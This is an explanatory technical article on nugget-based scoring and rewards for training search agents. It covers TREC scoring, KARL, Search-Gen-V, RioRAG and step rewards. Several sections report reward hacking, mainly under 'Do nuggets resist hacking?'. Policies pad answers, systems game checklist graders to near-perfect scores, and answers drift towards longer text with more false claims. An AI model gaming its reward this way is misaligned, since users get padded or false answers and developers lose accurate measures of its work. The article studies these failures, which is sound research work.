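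The obvious remedy is to measure precision too, as the share of the answer's facts that are on the list. Voorhees had to give this up because assessors could not count the facts in an answer. (How many are there in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'"?) But Voorhees also rejected recall alone, since a system could then get a perfect score by returning the entire document collection. The compromise was to use length as a stand-in. An answer has an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each nugget it contains, whether vital or not. Within the allowance, precision P is 1, and beyond it, P is the allowance divided by the length. The final score combines P with recall R:

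F = (β² + 1) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

With β = 1, this is the formula used for token F1. Voorhees set β to 5, which treats recall as five times as important as precision, and called the value arbitrary.

The table applies the 2003 rule to three versions of the Rosetta Stone answer: the 127-character original, the same answer padded to 3,000 characters, and a padded answer that happens to include the year 1799.

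| Answer | R | P | F with β = 5 | F with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Padded | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Padded, with the year | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.24 |

With β = 5, an answer more than twenty times as long as the short one scores higher if its padding contains one more vital fact.

This happened at TREC 2003. Xu, Licuanan and Weischedel (2003), in *TREC2003 QA at BBN*, submitted a crude baseline for comparison. It copied out sentences that mentioned the subject of the question, skipping those that mostly repeated earlier words, until the answer reached about 4,000 characters. It scored 0.49, higher than every other entry except their other three, the best of which scored 0.555. They thought that either the field was immature or long answers had "fooled" the recall-heavy score. *Answering Definition Questions Using Multiple Knowledge Sources*,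 by Hildebrandt, Katz and Lin (2004), gives good support for the second explanation. Their system scored 0.309 with answers averaging 620 characters, while the winner's averaged 2,059. When they recomputed the scores with β = 1, the winner's lead almost disappeared and their system scored well above the crude baseline.

Lowering β penalizes padding more, but no value suits every reader. Hildebrandt and colleagues point out that a student writing a term paper wants more recall than someone reading on a small screen. A length penalty is also the same for a false sentence as for a true one that isn't on the list, which is a problem because lists are incomplete. The 2003 list for the skier Alberto Tomba omitted that he is Italian. Other lists counted nearly the same fact twice. The one for tuberculosis included both "highly infectious lung disease" and "contagious respiratory disease". Assessors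 were also inconsistent. When Hildebrandt and colleagues submitted the same answers three times, their answer about Alger Hiss scored 0.671 once and zero twice.

### One score for six kinds of search

*KARL* ("Knowledge Agents via Reinforcement Learning"; Chang, Drozdov, Toshniwal and colleagues, 2026) uses nugget scoring in training. The agent starts from GLM 4.5 Air, an open model. Its only tool is a search engine that returns passages similar in meaning to the query. When its history gets too long, the agent summarizes it and continues from the summary.

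The researchers assembled six sets of test questions, which they call KARLBench, and scored all of them by nuggets.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Questions | Nuggets per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Find the one entity that meets several conditions | 830 | 1 |
| FinanceBench | Find and calculate figures from company reports | 150 | 1 |
| FreshStack | Solve a programming problem from documentation | 203 | 3.1 |
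| TREC-Biogen | Write a report from biomedical abstracts | 65 | 7.1 |
| PMBench | Gather facts from Databricks' internal meeting notes | 57 | 10.5 |
| QAMPARI | List every entity that meets a condition | 1,000 | 14.7 |

Nugget scores are appealing because they cover this whole range. With one nugget, scoring is the same as the familiar method of having a judge model compare a short answer with a reference. On QAMPARI, each entity on the correct list is a nugget. For FreshStack and PMBench, a language model splits each reference answer into nuggets once, before any grading, so every agent is graded against the same list. TREC-Biogen has several reference answers per question, so the model splits each of them and merges the lists.

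The judge model receives the question, the agent's answer and the nuggets, and labels each nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported. *KARL* doesn't state what partial support is worth. In its worked examples, the score is the number of supported nuggets divided by the total number of nuggets, so it doesn't distinguish vital nuggets from others. The judge's instructions don't mention false or irrelevant statements, and the paper describes no length allowance or other substitute for precision. The judge also doesn't see the documents that the agent cites, so it cannot check whether they support the answer. The reward therefore does less to discourage padding than the 2003 TREC formula.

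### Questions and nuggets that the agent writes

KARL trained on only two of the six tasks, BrowseComp-Plus and TREC-Biogen. All of its training questions are synthetic, written by the model that is about to be trained. For TREC-Biogen, the model gets four example questions and up to fifty steps to explore a collection of 26.8 million abstracts. It then proposes eight new questions, each with a list of nuggets and their citations. For BrowseComp-Plus, it also gets ten documents as starting points, which increased the questions' coverage of the collection by 25%.

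A model can write reference answers to questions that it later often fails, because the writing is easier. It builds each question around documents it has already found, but when solving, it has only the question and must find the documents itself.

The researchers then remove duplicates of known questions, using exact comparison and a judge model that looks for paraphrases. Training and test questions are still not fully separate. The four examples for TREC-Biogen come from the 65 test questions, so the training questions are modeled on test questions even after the paraphrases are removed. For BrowseComp-Plus, the researchers split the 830 questions, taking examples from 600 and testing on the other 230, but the duplicate check they describe compares new questions only with the 600, not the 230.

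### Filtering by pass rate

Next, the model attempts each new question eight times, and the researchers drop the questions it gets right every time or wrong every time. This is like the filtering in *DAPO*, except that it happens once, before training, instead of batch by batch.

A single nugget is either right or wrong, but a TREC-Biogen answer scores a fraction. The researchers turn these fractions into passes and failures with a threshold near the model's average score. The threshold was 0.6 in the first round of training and 0.7 in the second. For a separate agent trained only on TREC-Biogen, they used 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 over three rounds. For example, eight attempts at a question about two classes of cancer drug covered 60, 60, 70, 70, 70, 60, 60 and 80% of the nuggets. If the threshold is 0.7 and a score of 0.7 counts as a pass, four attempts pass and the question stays in the training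 data, but at 0.9 all eight fail and the question is removed.

The threshold makes the filter discard some useful questions. If eight attempts at a question score between 0.75 and 1, they all pass a threshold of 0.7 and the filter discards the question, even though the scores distinguish better answers from worse ones. *KARL* mentions the thresholds only when describing the filter, so the reward in training is presumably still the fraction.

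The filter also removes some questions with wrong reference answers, but only when no attempt matches the reference. One synthetic question was which of four technology companies had a first chief executive who was not a founder and whom an early investor had appointed. The reference answer was Tesla, but the correct answer was Apple. Seven of the eight attempts gave Apple and scored 0, while the eighth gave Tesla and scored 1. One pass in eight is enough to keep a question, and training on this one would have reinforced the wrong answer.

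For such cases, a second filter has another model read the question, the reference and the eight attempts, and reject questions that are ambiguous or have a wrong reference. It rejected the Tesla question. It also rejected the one about cancer drugs, because one of the ten nuggets said the drugs had lasting success against a form of bowel cancer that generally resists them. The false nugget would probably have done less harm than the false reference. None of the eight attempts included it, so it lowered every score by the same tenth and left the differences between them unchanged. Training would have rewarded the false claim only once some attempt included it.

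On BrowseComp-Plus, the second filter rejected 5.8% of the questions that reached it in the first round, and the researchers skipped it in the second round. They did not test whether it improved the trained agent. For TREC-Biogen, *KARL* describes such a filter in the main text but says in an appendix that there was none.

These steps remove most of the questions. Of the 13,882 questions that the model wrote for BrowseComp-Plus in the first round, only 1,218 (8.8%) remained. For TREC-Biogen, 6,270 of 13,728 remained. In the second round, the improved model solved many more of its own BrowseComp-Plus questions on every attempt, so questions of the right difficulty were harder to find.

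### How a graded score enters training

GRPO collects fresh rollouts from the policy as it changes. KARL instead uses OAPL, which collects a large batch of rollouts from a frozen copy of the model, π₀, and then trains the model on that batch. The trained model becomes the next frozen copy. This is called off-policy training because the rollouts come from an older model than the one being updated. Training off-policy let the researchers reuse one batch for several training runs.

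The objective is the one given earlier, average reward minus β times the KL divergence (this β has nothing to do with the one in the F score). For that objective, mathematicians can write down the ideal policy exactly. It multiplies the old probability of each rollout by a factor that grows with the reward:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( (r − V) / β )

V is a baseline, which OAPL estimates from the group of rollouts on the same question as β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β). The loss measures how far the policy is from this ideal:

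loss = ( β · ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) − (r − V) )²

Suppose four rollouts score 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, and β is 0.5. Then V is about 0.62. The loss reaches zero when the best rollout is 1.43 times as probable as it was under the frozen copy, the worst is 0.64 times as probable, and the middle two are 0.96 times as probable. (The researchers actually use one value of β for V and another for the rest of the loss.)

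So the size of the reward matters. If the four scores were 0.58, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.62, the best rollout would become only about 4% more probable. GRPO would treat the two groups identically because it divides by the standard deviation, which is why the Rufus-Air researchers dropped that step. A noisy judge often shifts a nugget score by a fraction of a nugget, so a loss that keeps small gaps small seems to suit these scores. But the KARL researchers chose OAPL for its efficiency and stability with large models, and they did not compare the two methods on nugget scores.

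Each summary that the agent writes during a long search also gets the reward of the whole rollout. This signal is very indirect, but it worked. On BrowseComp-Plus, accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.54 when the original model did the searching and an agent trained on that task wrote the summaries.

### Results on trained and untrained tasks

The table gives scores out of 100 for the original model, two agents each trained on one task, and KARL, which was trained on both.

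| Test | Nuggets per question | Original | TREC-Biogen only | BrowseComp-Plus only | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 1 | 44.7 | 42.2 | 59.6 | 58.5 |
| FinanceBench | 1 | 72.7 | 68.3 | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| FreshStack | 3.1 | 52.9 | 56.7 | 51.6 | 55.2 |
| TREC-Biogen | 7.1 | 66.0 | 85.0 | 68.0 | 80.2 |
| PMBench | 10.5 | 33.4 | 37.5 | 32.4 | 35.7 |
| QAMPARI | 14.7 | 45.9 | 50.8 | 44.1 | 47.8 |

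KARL gained about 14 points on each of the tasks it trained on, and between 1.9 and 3.3 points on the four others. The gains on those four are consistent but small. On FinanceBench, 3.3 points is five more correct answers out of 150.

Training on TREC-Biogen alone, with its long lists of nuggets, raised the score on every test with several nuggets and lowered it on both tests with one. Training on BrowseComp-Plus alone raised the score on both single-nugget tests and lowered it on every other test except TREC-Biogen, where it rose by 2 points. The two tasks also differ in subject and search length, so the number of nuggets may not be the cause. Still, these results are what one would expect if a recall reward over many facts trains an agent to be comprehensive and a reward for one fact trains it to commit to an answer.

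The researchers claim that training on varied tasks generalises substantially better than training on one. But KARL averaged 53.7 and the agent trained only on TREC-Biogen averaged 53.3 on the four tasks that neither had trained on. The TREC-Biogen agent, which had three rounds of training to KARL's two, beat KARL on three of the four, and KARL's average was higher because of its score on FinanceBench. A better argument for mixing the tasks is that it avoids the losses that came with training on each one alone.

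They also tried distillation, in which the original model learns to imitate rollouts from the two single-task agents. With one attempt per question, the result was about as good as KARL. The difference appeared when the agent made several attempts in parallel and then wrote a final answer from all of them. On the trained tasks the distilled model improved from 69.1 to 75.3, but on the others only from 59.4 to 59.6, whereas KARL improved on both. (The averages for the other tasks seem to leave out PMBench, without which KARL's own score for one attempt is 59.7.)

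KARL also needed parallel attempts to match Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic. As of March 2026, KARL averaged 58.9 over the six tests with one attempt, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.6) and behind Opus 4.6 (67.5). With ten attempts merged into one answer, KARL matched the score Opus got with one attempt, at roughly two thirds of the cost per question and in a little over half the time. However, KARL had trained for two of the six tests. On the other four, KARL scored 62.7 and Opus 62.3.

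Merging ten answers also makes it easier to collect nuggets, and the score doesn't penalise any errors included with them. This can't fully explain the gain, though, because KARL's score with ten attempts also rose by about 9 points on each of the two tests with a single nugget.

### What the reward contributed

KARL clearly works as a system, but it is hard to say how much nugget scoring contributed, because the questions, filters, training method and reward were all used together. The researchers did not train a second agent on the same questions with a different reward, such as a single overall verdict on each report or a nugget score with a length allowance. *Custom Models at Scale*, Databricks' summary of a talk by its chief AI scientist, attributes 90% of the success of reinforcement learning to data quality.

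The same kind of score is also used both to train the agent and to evaluate it, so if KARL had learned to pad its answers, its test scores would have gone up. *KARL* doesn't report average answer lengths or the number of false statements before and after training, but it does compare answers to the question about fractures in both hands. The better of two answers from the original model covered five of the nine nuggets in 2,752 characters, while KARL's best answer covered all nine in 5,476.

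Part of that improvement comes from more thorough research. The original model searched for the standard causes, such as osteoporosis and cancer. After seizures came up in its first results, KARL searched for them separately, and it also searched for drugs that weaken bone. But the answer also doubled in length. If every nugget counts as vital, the TREC formula gives KARL's answer 0.84 and the original model's 0.51 with β = 5, but 0.28 and 0.27 with β = 1. The formula's allowance of 100 characters per fact was meant for short definitions and is harsh on a medical report, so the β = 1 scores aren't a fair judgment of KARL. They do show that the size of the improvement depends heavily on ignoring length.

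The same doubt applies to the evidence that training taught the model new abilities. On TREC-Biogen, the agent trained on that task got a higher best score in two attempts than the original model did in sixteen. The researchers take this to mean that training did more than make good answers more frequent. They may be right, but the best score would also rise if every answer contained more material.

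BrowseComp-Plus gives cleaner evidence because each question has only one fact to find, so listing more facts does little to help. The filter had removed synthetic questions that the original model failed in all sixteen attempts. After training on other questions, the agent solved 37% of these at least once. On 87 test questions where the original model and KARL both always found all the necessary documents, the share of correct answers rose from 53% to 71%, and the average number of searches fell from 91 to 32. The reward taught the agent something about when to stop and what to conclude. It may also have taught the agent to stop too soon, since KARL gave up early more often than the original model. In one case, it retrieved the right cricket scorecard but abandoned the question after thirteen searches without adding up the runs.

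Human judgements would be the best check on the long answers. Databricks' *Meet KARL* reports that in internal tests with human users, KARL gave "better and more comprehensive responses" than the company's existing products and the latest frontier models, but it includes no figures. A recall reward should make answers more comprehensive whether or not they are also padded. Checking for padding would require counting the false and irrelevant statements in answers from before and after training.

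## Making the facts and the checker by machine: Search-Gen-V and RioRAG

KARL's nuggets came from reference answers, or from the model that had written the questions. A question typed into a search engine, such as why people are boycotting Starbucks, comes with neither. To reward answers to such a question fact by fact, a developer has to find the facts and then check thousands of rollouts against them at an affordable cost. *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates both jobs. A pipeline of language-model calls writes the nuggets, and a small model called Search-Gen-V checks answers against them.

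### Finding the facts

NIST's assessors wrote nuggets from documents they had judged relevant. They could not read a whole collection, so they judged a pool of top-ranked search results and missed any fact that appeared only further down. This pool bias distorts a reward. Suppose a question has ten good facts and the pool contains six of them. An answer with only those six scores 1, while an answer with eight facts, including the four that the pool missed, scores 4/6, or 0.67. Training would push the policy towards the facts that are easiest to find.

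Ma and colleagues try to find the missing passages by searching repeatedly with altered queries, which form a tree with the user's question at its root. A search engine returns passages of five to ten sentences, and the pipeline keeps those above a similarity threshold, because a fixed number per query would be too many for some queries and too few for others. A large Qwen model then uses each passage to rewrite the query. It can substitute a synonym or a broader or narrower term, or add a limit of time, place or topic. For instance, a passage about Starbucks's holiday cups might lead to a query about the cups alone. Each new query retrieves more passages, which the model uses to write more queries. A branch ends when a query returns no unseen passage, or when a passage leads only to queries that resemble earlier ones.

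The stopping point therefore depends on what counts as a similar query, and the model's instructions contradict each other on this. One rule treats "older people" and "elderly individuals" as different, to widen the search, and the next treats them as the same. The tree stops when this search engine and this rewriter find nothing new, which may be well before all the relevant facts have been found. Ma and colleagues don't report how many facts the tree found that a pool would have missed.

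Each passage also has to fit the time period the question is about. Without this check, a search over old web pages would return passages about earlier iPhones for a question about the iPhone 17's camera. The model first determines what kind of fit the question needs. A question about floods in 2015 needs passages about 2015, but one about the causes of a 2015 crisis can use earlier material, and one about the effects of the 2008 financial crisis can use later material.

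The model then extracts nuggets, each a complete statement of about 10 to 20 words, and discards those with no solid connection to the question. It merges near-duplicates and labels each remaining nugget "vital" or "okay" (useful but not essential). Vital nuggets have a weight of 1 and okay nuggets 0.5, as in the Rosetta Stone example.

For the Starbucks question, this produced 20 nuggets, 12 of them vital. TREC had already labelled relevant passages for this question, so the pipeline skipped the tree. The list is usable but rough. "Some people are boycotting Starbucks because of the cups" is labelled vital, while a more precise nugget about the minimalist red holiday cups is labelled only okay, and an answer that describes the red cups can get credit for both. The listed events date from roughly 2012 to 2018, but TREC's organisers compiled the question set in July 2024. An agent that searched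 the live web and reported the reasons people gave in 2024 would get no credit for them. The date check would not have helped, because it accepts any passage when the query names no period.

Building a list with the full tree takes one to two hours per question on average. NIST's assessors need about two and a half hours to write one by hand from documents they have already judged, so the machine's main advantage is probably that it can work on many questions at once.

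### A small checker trained on a larger one's labels

The pipeline makes each list once, but the checker has to run on every rollout. The checker, Search-Gen-V, is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to copy the labels of a larger teacher model. To choose the teacher, Ma and colleagues compared Gemini-2.5-Flash with a majority vote among outputs of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. Where the two disagreed, human experts preferred Gemini's label 281 times and the majority label 225 times (about 42% of cases), with 31 ties. Ma and colleagues therefore chose Gemini.

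The small model first learned to reproduce Gemini's short reasoning and labels, then trained with DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. In the second stage, agreement with Gemini's labels made up 70% of the reward, and giving the reasoning and labels in the required format made up the other 30%.

Long answers are hard for a small model to check all at once, so the software splits them into blocks of about a paragraph. The checker compares each block with every nugget, using the same three labels as KARL's judge, and each nugget keeps the best label it receives from any block. Most blocks are unrelated to most nuggets, so about 85% of the original training labels were "not supported". Ma and colleagues resampled the data to reduce this to 49%, because otherwise the model could do well by giving that label nearly every time.

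Taking the best label can distort the reward. If one paragraph mentions that the Rosetta Stone came from Egypt and another gives the year 1799, the nugget "Found in Egypt in 1799" may get only partial support because neither paragraph states both facts. An answer can also contradict itself without penalty, calling the stone basalt in one paragraph and granodiorite in another. Longer answers are also more likely to get credit for facts they don't contain. Suppose the checker wrongly finds a missing fact in 2% of blocks, independently of one another. An answer with five blocks gets credit for that fact about 10% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵), and one with twenty blocks about 33% of the time.

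The table compares Search-Gen-V with the same model before training and with the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones. DeepResearch Bench consists of demanding questions whose answers are reports.

| Test | Untrained 4B | Search-Gen-V 4B | Qwen 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set (84 TREC questions), single blocks | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
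| Validation set, whole answers | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| HotpotQA (short answers) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| HotpotQA, after accepting exact matches | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Training clearly helped on long answers, where the small model came close to one with almost sixty times as many parameters. Training mattered less on HotpotQA, where exact match alone scored 0.82, better than any of the three models alone. The best method accepted exact matches and used a model to judge only the remaining answers. With this method, the untrained 4B model did nearly as well as the others.

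However, all these tests treat Gemini's labels as correct, so the scores measure how closely a model agrees with Gemini. Search-Gen-V was trained to imitate Gemini, unlike the large Qwen model. If Gemini gives too much credit for vague statements, a model that imitates it closely will do the same, and its scores won't drop.

Ma and colleagues also compared Search-Gen-V's scores for 119 long answers with another Gemini model's ratings of how comprehensive the answers were, and found a correlation of 0.7. This supports using the scores to measure coverage, but it can't show whether the answers were accurate or concise.

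### Agreement with human assessors

The best evidence on how machine-made nuggets compare with human ones comes from TREC 2024, where research groups submitted systems that answered questions from Bing's logs in up to 400 words. The organisers tested a method called AutoNuggetizer, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o for every step. The model reads relevant passages ten at a time while revising a list of nuggets, labels each nugget vital or okay, keeps at most 20, and matches them to the answers.

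*Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of how much GPT-4o and a NIST assessor can differ on the same answer. The question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. GPT-4o's list had nine vital nuggets, and GPT-4o found four fully supported in the answer, for a score of 0.44. The assessor's list had six, and the assessor found one fully supported, for a score of 0.17. Both lists included the fact that rulers transported captives to coastal slave forts. The answer said that rulers took captives to the coast and sold them there, which was enough for GPT-4o but not for the assessor.

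The full study, *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025), covers 45 systems and 56 questions. For 36 questions, the assessors edited a list that GPT-4o had drafted, and for the other 20 they wrote one from scratch. They did all the matching by hand. The study measures agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.5 means the rankings agree on 75% of pairs.

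The automatic scores agreed well with the human ones when ranking whole systems by their vital nuggets. Against the edited lists, τ was 0.887, which means about 94% of pairs of systems were ranked in the same order. Against the handwritten lists, τ was 0.727, or about 86% of pairs. Part of the difference comes from the handwritten lists covering fewer questions, since τ was 0.826 on a sample of 20 edited lists. The rest may be because the edited lists began as GPT-4o's own drafts.

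Agreement was much weaker on how to rank different answers to the same question. The average τ per question was between 0.36 and 0.54, or agreement on roughly 68 to 77% of pairs, depending on the type of human list and whether okay nuggets counted. When the researchers ranked all answers to all questions together, τ was between 0.30 and 0.44. The first report, based on 21 questions, showed the same pattern. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the method can replace people for comparing systems but is inadequate for diagnosing individual answers.

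The per-question figure is what matters for training, because GRPO compares rollouts on the same question. It may be too high, since answers from one policy are probably more alike than answers from 45 systems, which makes them harder to rank. System rankings look better because errors on different questions cancel out in the average. In training, random errors mostly slow learning down, but systematic errors are worse. If GPT-4o always accepts "the coast" for "coastal slave forts", the policy can learn to give vague answers.

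The study also suggests focusing human effort on deciding which facts belong on the list. When GPT-4o only matched nuggets from the edited lists and did not write its own, the average τ per question rose from 0.490 to 0.662, so much of the disagreement was about the choice of facts. Ma and colleagues left that choice entirely to a model.

### RioRAG: rewarding what the pages contain

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained a policy on machine-made nuggets. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model writes its answer from documents that a search engine found. Their method, RioRAG, used 10,000 questions from a collection of requests for simple explanations, but not the human answers that came with them.

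For each question, software retrieves a set of web pages and the policy writes an answer from them. To score the answer, the verifier first has a language model read each page separately and extract key points, each a single sentence. The model then merges the points from all pages into one checklist, dropping duplicates and irrelevant items. If sources conflict, it writes an item saying that some studies suggest one thing and others another. The score is the share of checklist items that the answer covers. Reading one page at a time keeps the inputs short, and with parallel processing the verifier takes 0.98 seconds per training sample, compared with 1.19 seconds for a judge that reads everything at once.

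RioRAG builds the checklist from the same pages that the policy receives, so the reward measures how fully the answer covers their content. It doesn't account for whether better pages existed, and if a false claim on a page becomes a checklist item, the answer earns credit for repeating it. RioRAG therefore trains a model to write from sources more than to search for them.

To discourage padding, Wang and colleagues reduce the score s of any answer whose length l exceeds a threshold l₀:

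reward = s · exp( −k · ((l − l₀) / d)ᵐ )

Here d sets how quickly the penalty grows, and k and m set its shape. With illustrative values of d = 500, k = 1, m = 2 and a threshold of 500 words, a 500-word answer that covers 60% of the checklist gets 0.60. A 750-word answer that covers 80% gets 0.80 × 0.78, or 0.62, and a 1,000-word answer that covers everything gets 0.37. The model's reasoning before the answer doesn't count towards the length. The threshold is fixed, so long answers are penalised even when the question needs them. In the old TREC formula, the allowance grew with the number of nuggets found.

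The table gives average results on LongFact, a benchmark of fact-seeking questions in 38 subjects. Fact recall is the share of reference facts that an answer contains, and information density is the number of facts relative to the answer's length.

| Method | Fact recall | Information density |
|---|---|---|
| Model given pages, no training | 49.6 | 53.5 |
| Best supervised fine-tuning | 63.2 | 119.7 |
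| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 62.8 | 102.7 |
| RioRAG | 72.8 | 138.8 |
| RioRAG without the length penalty | 56.2 | 91.3 |
| RioRAG with a single score from a 32B judge | 54.7 | 97.2 |
| RioRAG with a checklist made from whole pages | 37.0 | 77.3 |

On a second benchmark, RAGChecker, RioRAG also had the highest fact recall, at 66.3. Its rate of hallucination (false facts that appear in none of the retrieved pages) was the lowest, at 20.9, compared with 37.0 for the untrained model. This is better evidence than KARL's developers gave for their long answers, because RAGChecker counts false statements as well as facts found.

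The last row is odd. Training with a checklist made from whole pages left the model worse than it was before training. Removing any one part of the method lowered the score by at least 16 points, and the whole gain from training was 23 points. Either the parts depend heavily on each other or the runs vary a lot. Wang and colleagues give one score per variant, so it is hard to know which.

Without the length penalty, the answers became far too long over about 140 training steps, while the reward hardly changed. Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking. But the extra text added little reward, so the policy may simply have drifted towards longer answers because nothing discouraged them. With the penalty, the answers first grew and then shrank, and the reward held steady.

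### Do nuggets resist hacking?

Ma and colleagues claim that nugget rewards are resistant to hacking because they measure whether a search agent has done its job, which is to find and state the right facts. They contrast these rewards with judges that compare whole answers and with general criteria such as fluency. The argument has some force, since an impressive opening or a confident tone doesn't raise the score when the checker is testing for the size of a court award. But it assumes that the checker is right and that the list of facts covers everything a reader cares about. They also have no experiment to support it, because they had not yet used Search-Gen-V to train a policy.

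A system can earn a near-perfect score without a matching gain in quality. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Crucible, a system that writes its own nuggets and then fills its report with sentences that address them. Crucible covered 58% of the nuggets on lists people had written without a language model's help, compared with 18% for a common research agent. In a companion study, *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026), the researchers gave Crucible the human lists and let it filter its sentences with the evaluator's prompts. It then scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure. When the researchers read one such report beside an ordinary Crucible report, they could not agree which had more relevant facts.

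Learning to predict a good list of facts could be counted as a success, at least where the checker is right, because a report containing all of those facts is arguably what the reader wanted. A one-sentence text that meets every criterion is harder to defend. In *ACTG-ARL* (2025), a policy trained to write scientific abstracts to a specification received full marks for a single short sentence that satisfied all eight criteria, each checked on its own.

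The closest to a proper test is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI. The researchers trained a 7B Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, using weighted checklists that consist largely of facts to mention. One set of runs used a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, and the other a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the checker had newly marked as satisfied and had three leading models judge them again. They counted a mark as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

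With the weak checker, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. Scores on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. RioRAG's plotted run ended at about step 140, before a decline like this would have shown. With the strong checker, the share of wrong credits stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. Both checkers made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting half of a two-part criterion or a passage that was merely on the right topic, and nugget checkers face the same decisions.

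Even the strong checker did not produce better answers overall. The three leading models preferred the trained policy on 86% of medical questions when they judged with the checklist, but preferred the untrained model on 78% when they judged without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the checklist weight was for including something, and very little was for avoiding errors. During training, the answers grew longer and contained more false claims.

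A nugget list contains only things to include, so a policy trained on one has at least as much reason to pad its answers. A length penalty and the ability to copy facts from the pages in front of it may have protected RioRAG's policy, whereas the model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained answered without a search engine. That could explain why hallucination was lower after RioRAG's training, while false claims increased in the Scale AI runs. Testing this would require training a search agent against a nugget checker for several hundred steps and having independent judges count the false statements during training.

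## Rewarding the search as well as the answer

An outcome reward gives every search in a rollout the same credit. Suppose an agent working on the river question searches for opera houses in Vienna, then for Mozart's birthplace, then for the river through Salzburg. If its final answer is wrong, training discourages all three queries, including the two that found something useful. A step reward instead scores a single action, such as one search. It needs a measure of progress, which can come from the reference answer and the records behind it.

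### Measuring progress towards a known answer

Some question sets record which documents contain the facts behind each answer, so a developer can reward an agent for finding them. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, built 14,000 questions by linking facts from a public database, and kept the Wikipedia passages behind each fact. One question is which dynasty the father of Burma's king from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. It breaks into three subquestions: who the king was, who his father was, and which dynasty the father came from. Coverage is the share of subquestions whose passages the agent has retrieved. One search returned the passages for the king and the dynasty but not the one naming the father, so coverage was 2/3. The agent's reward for each search is any increase in coverage over the previous maximum, so it gets nothing extra for finding the same passage twice.

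Another option is to give credit for following a reference path, meaning a short list of searches that leads to the answer. In the method of Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Search-P1*, a large model sees each training question with its correct answer and writes the path. During training, a judge model counts how many of the listed steps the agent accomplished, in any order:

path score = (steps covered / steps in the path) × (steps covered / searches made)

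An agent that covers two of three steps in four searches gets 2/3 × 2/4, or 1/3. The listed path may not be the only good one, so the judge also scores how well the agent carried out its own plan, and the higher of the two scores counts. The reward weights this path score at 0.3, the answer at 0.6 and format at 0.1. The path score applies to the whole rollout, so it rewards a good sequence of searches but doesn't credit individual ones.

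The third measure needs only the reference answer. After each search, the software computes how probable the model now makes that answer, and the search earns the change. Suppose the probability of "Salzach" is 0.05 before any search, then 0.30, 0.25 and 0.80 after the three searches. The step rewards are +0.25, −0.05 and +0.55. Their sum depends only on the first and last values, because everything in between cancels:

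(0.30 − 0.05) + (0.25 − 0.30) + (0.80 − 0.25) = 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75

All rollouts on a question start from the same probability, so the total depends only on the probability at the end. An agent can't raise its total just by making more searches, or by following misleading results and then recovering. It also gains nothing from using fewer searches, since a single search that reached 0.80 would earn the same 0.75. The step rewards only determine how the total is divided among the searches.

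Practical versions can lose this property. Information gain-based policy optimisation (IGPO), as Zhao and colleagues describe it, rewards each step by the change in log probability. The rewards for the three steps become +1.79, −0.18 and +1.16, which still sum to log(0.80/0.05) = 2.77. But IGPO then subtracts the whole group's average step reward from each step's reward (and divides by the standard deviation), so the total depends on the number of searches. If searches on a hard question lower the probability on average, a search that changes nothing gets a positive reward.

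### Three methods under equal conditions

Developers of step rewards have reported large gains. For example, *Process vs. Outcome Reward* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports better results than Search-R1 on five benchmarks, with 5,000 training examples instead of 90,000. But each group has used its own documents, questions and settings, so it is hard to know what caused the gains.

In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared three methods against a plain outcome reward, using the same code, the same 9,000 training questions and a limit of four searches. They used the copy of Wikipedia to which they had added the missing documents. Of the three methods, only IGPO checks a search directly against the reference answer. The other two, GiGPO and Tree-GRPO, derive finer-grained credit from the final outcomes. GiGPO finds points where different rollouts on a question reached similar states, and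 compares the agent's next actions based on how each rollout ended. Tree-GRPO restarts rollouts from intermediate points and compares the final answers of the branches.

The table shows average exact-match scores on five question sets. The tool format is the notation the model uses to write its searches. Qwen's chat models can already use the Hermes format, and the other format uses Search-R1's markers.

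| Model and tool format | Outcome only | GiGPO | Tree-GRPO | IGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.5 | 47.2 | 44.6 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.2 | 44.6 | 41.8 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 | 42.4 | 45.4 | 44.9 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Search-R1 | 39.6 | 41.2 | 41.3 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Search-R1 | 45.5 | 43.5 | 40.5 | 29.7 |

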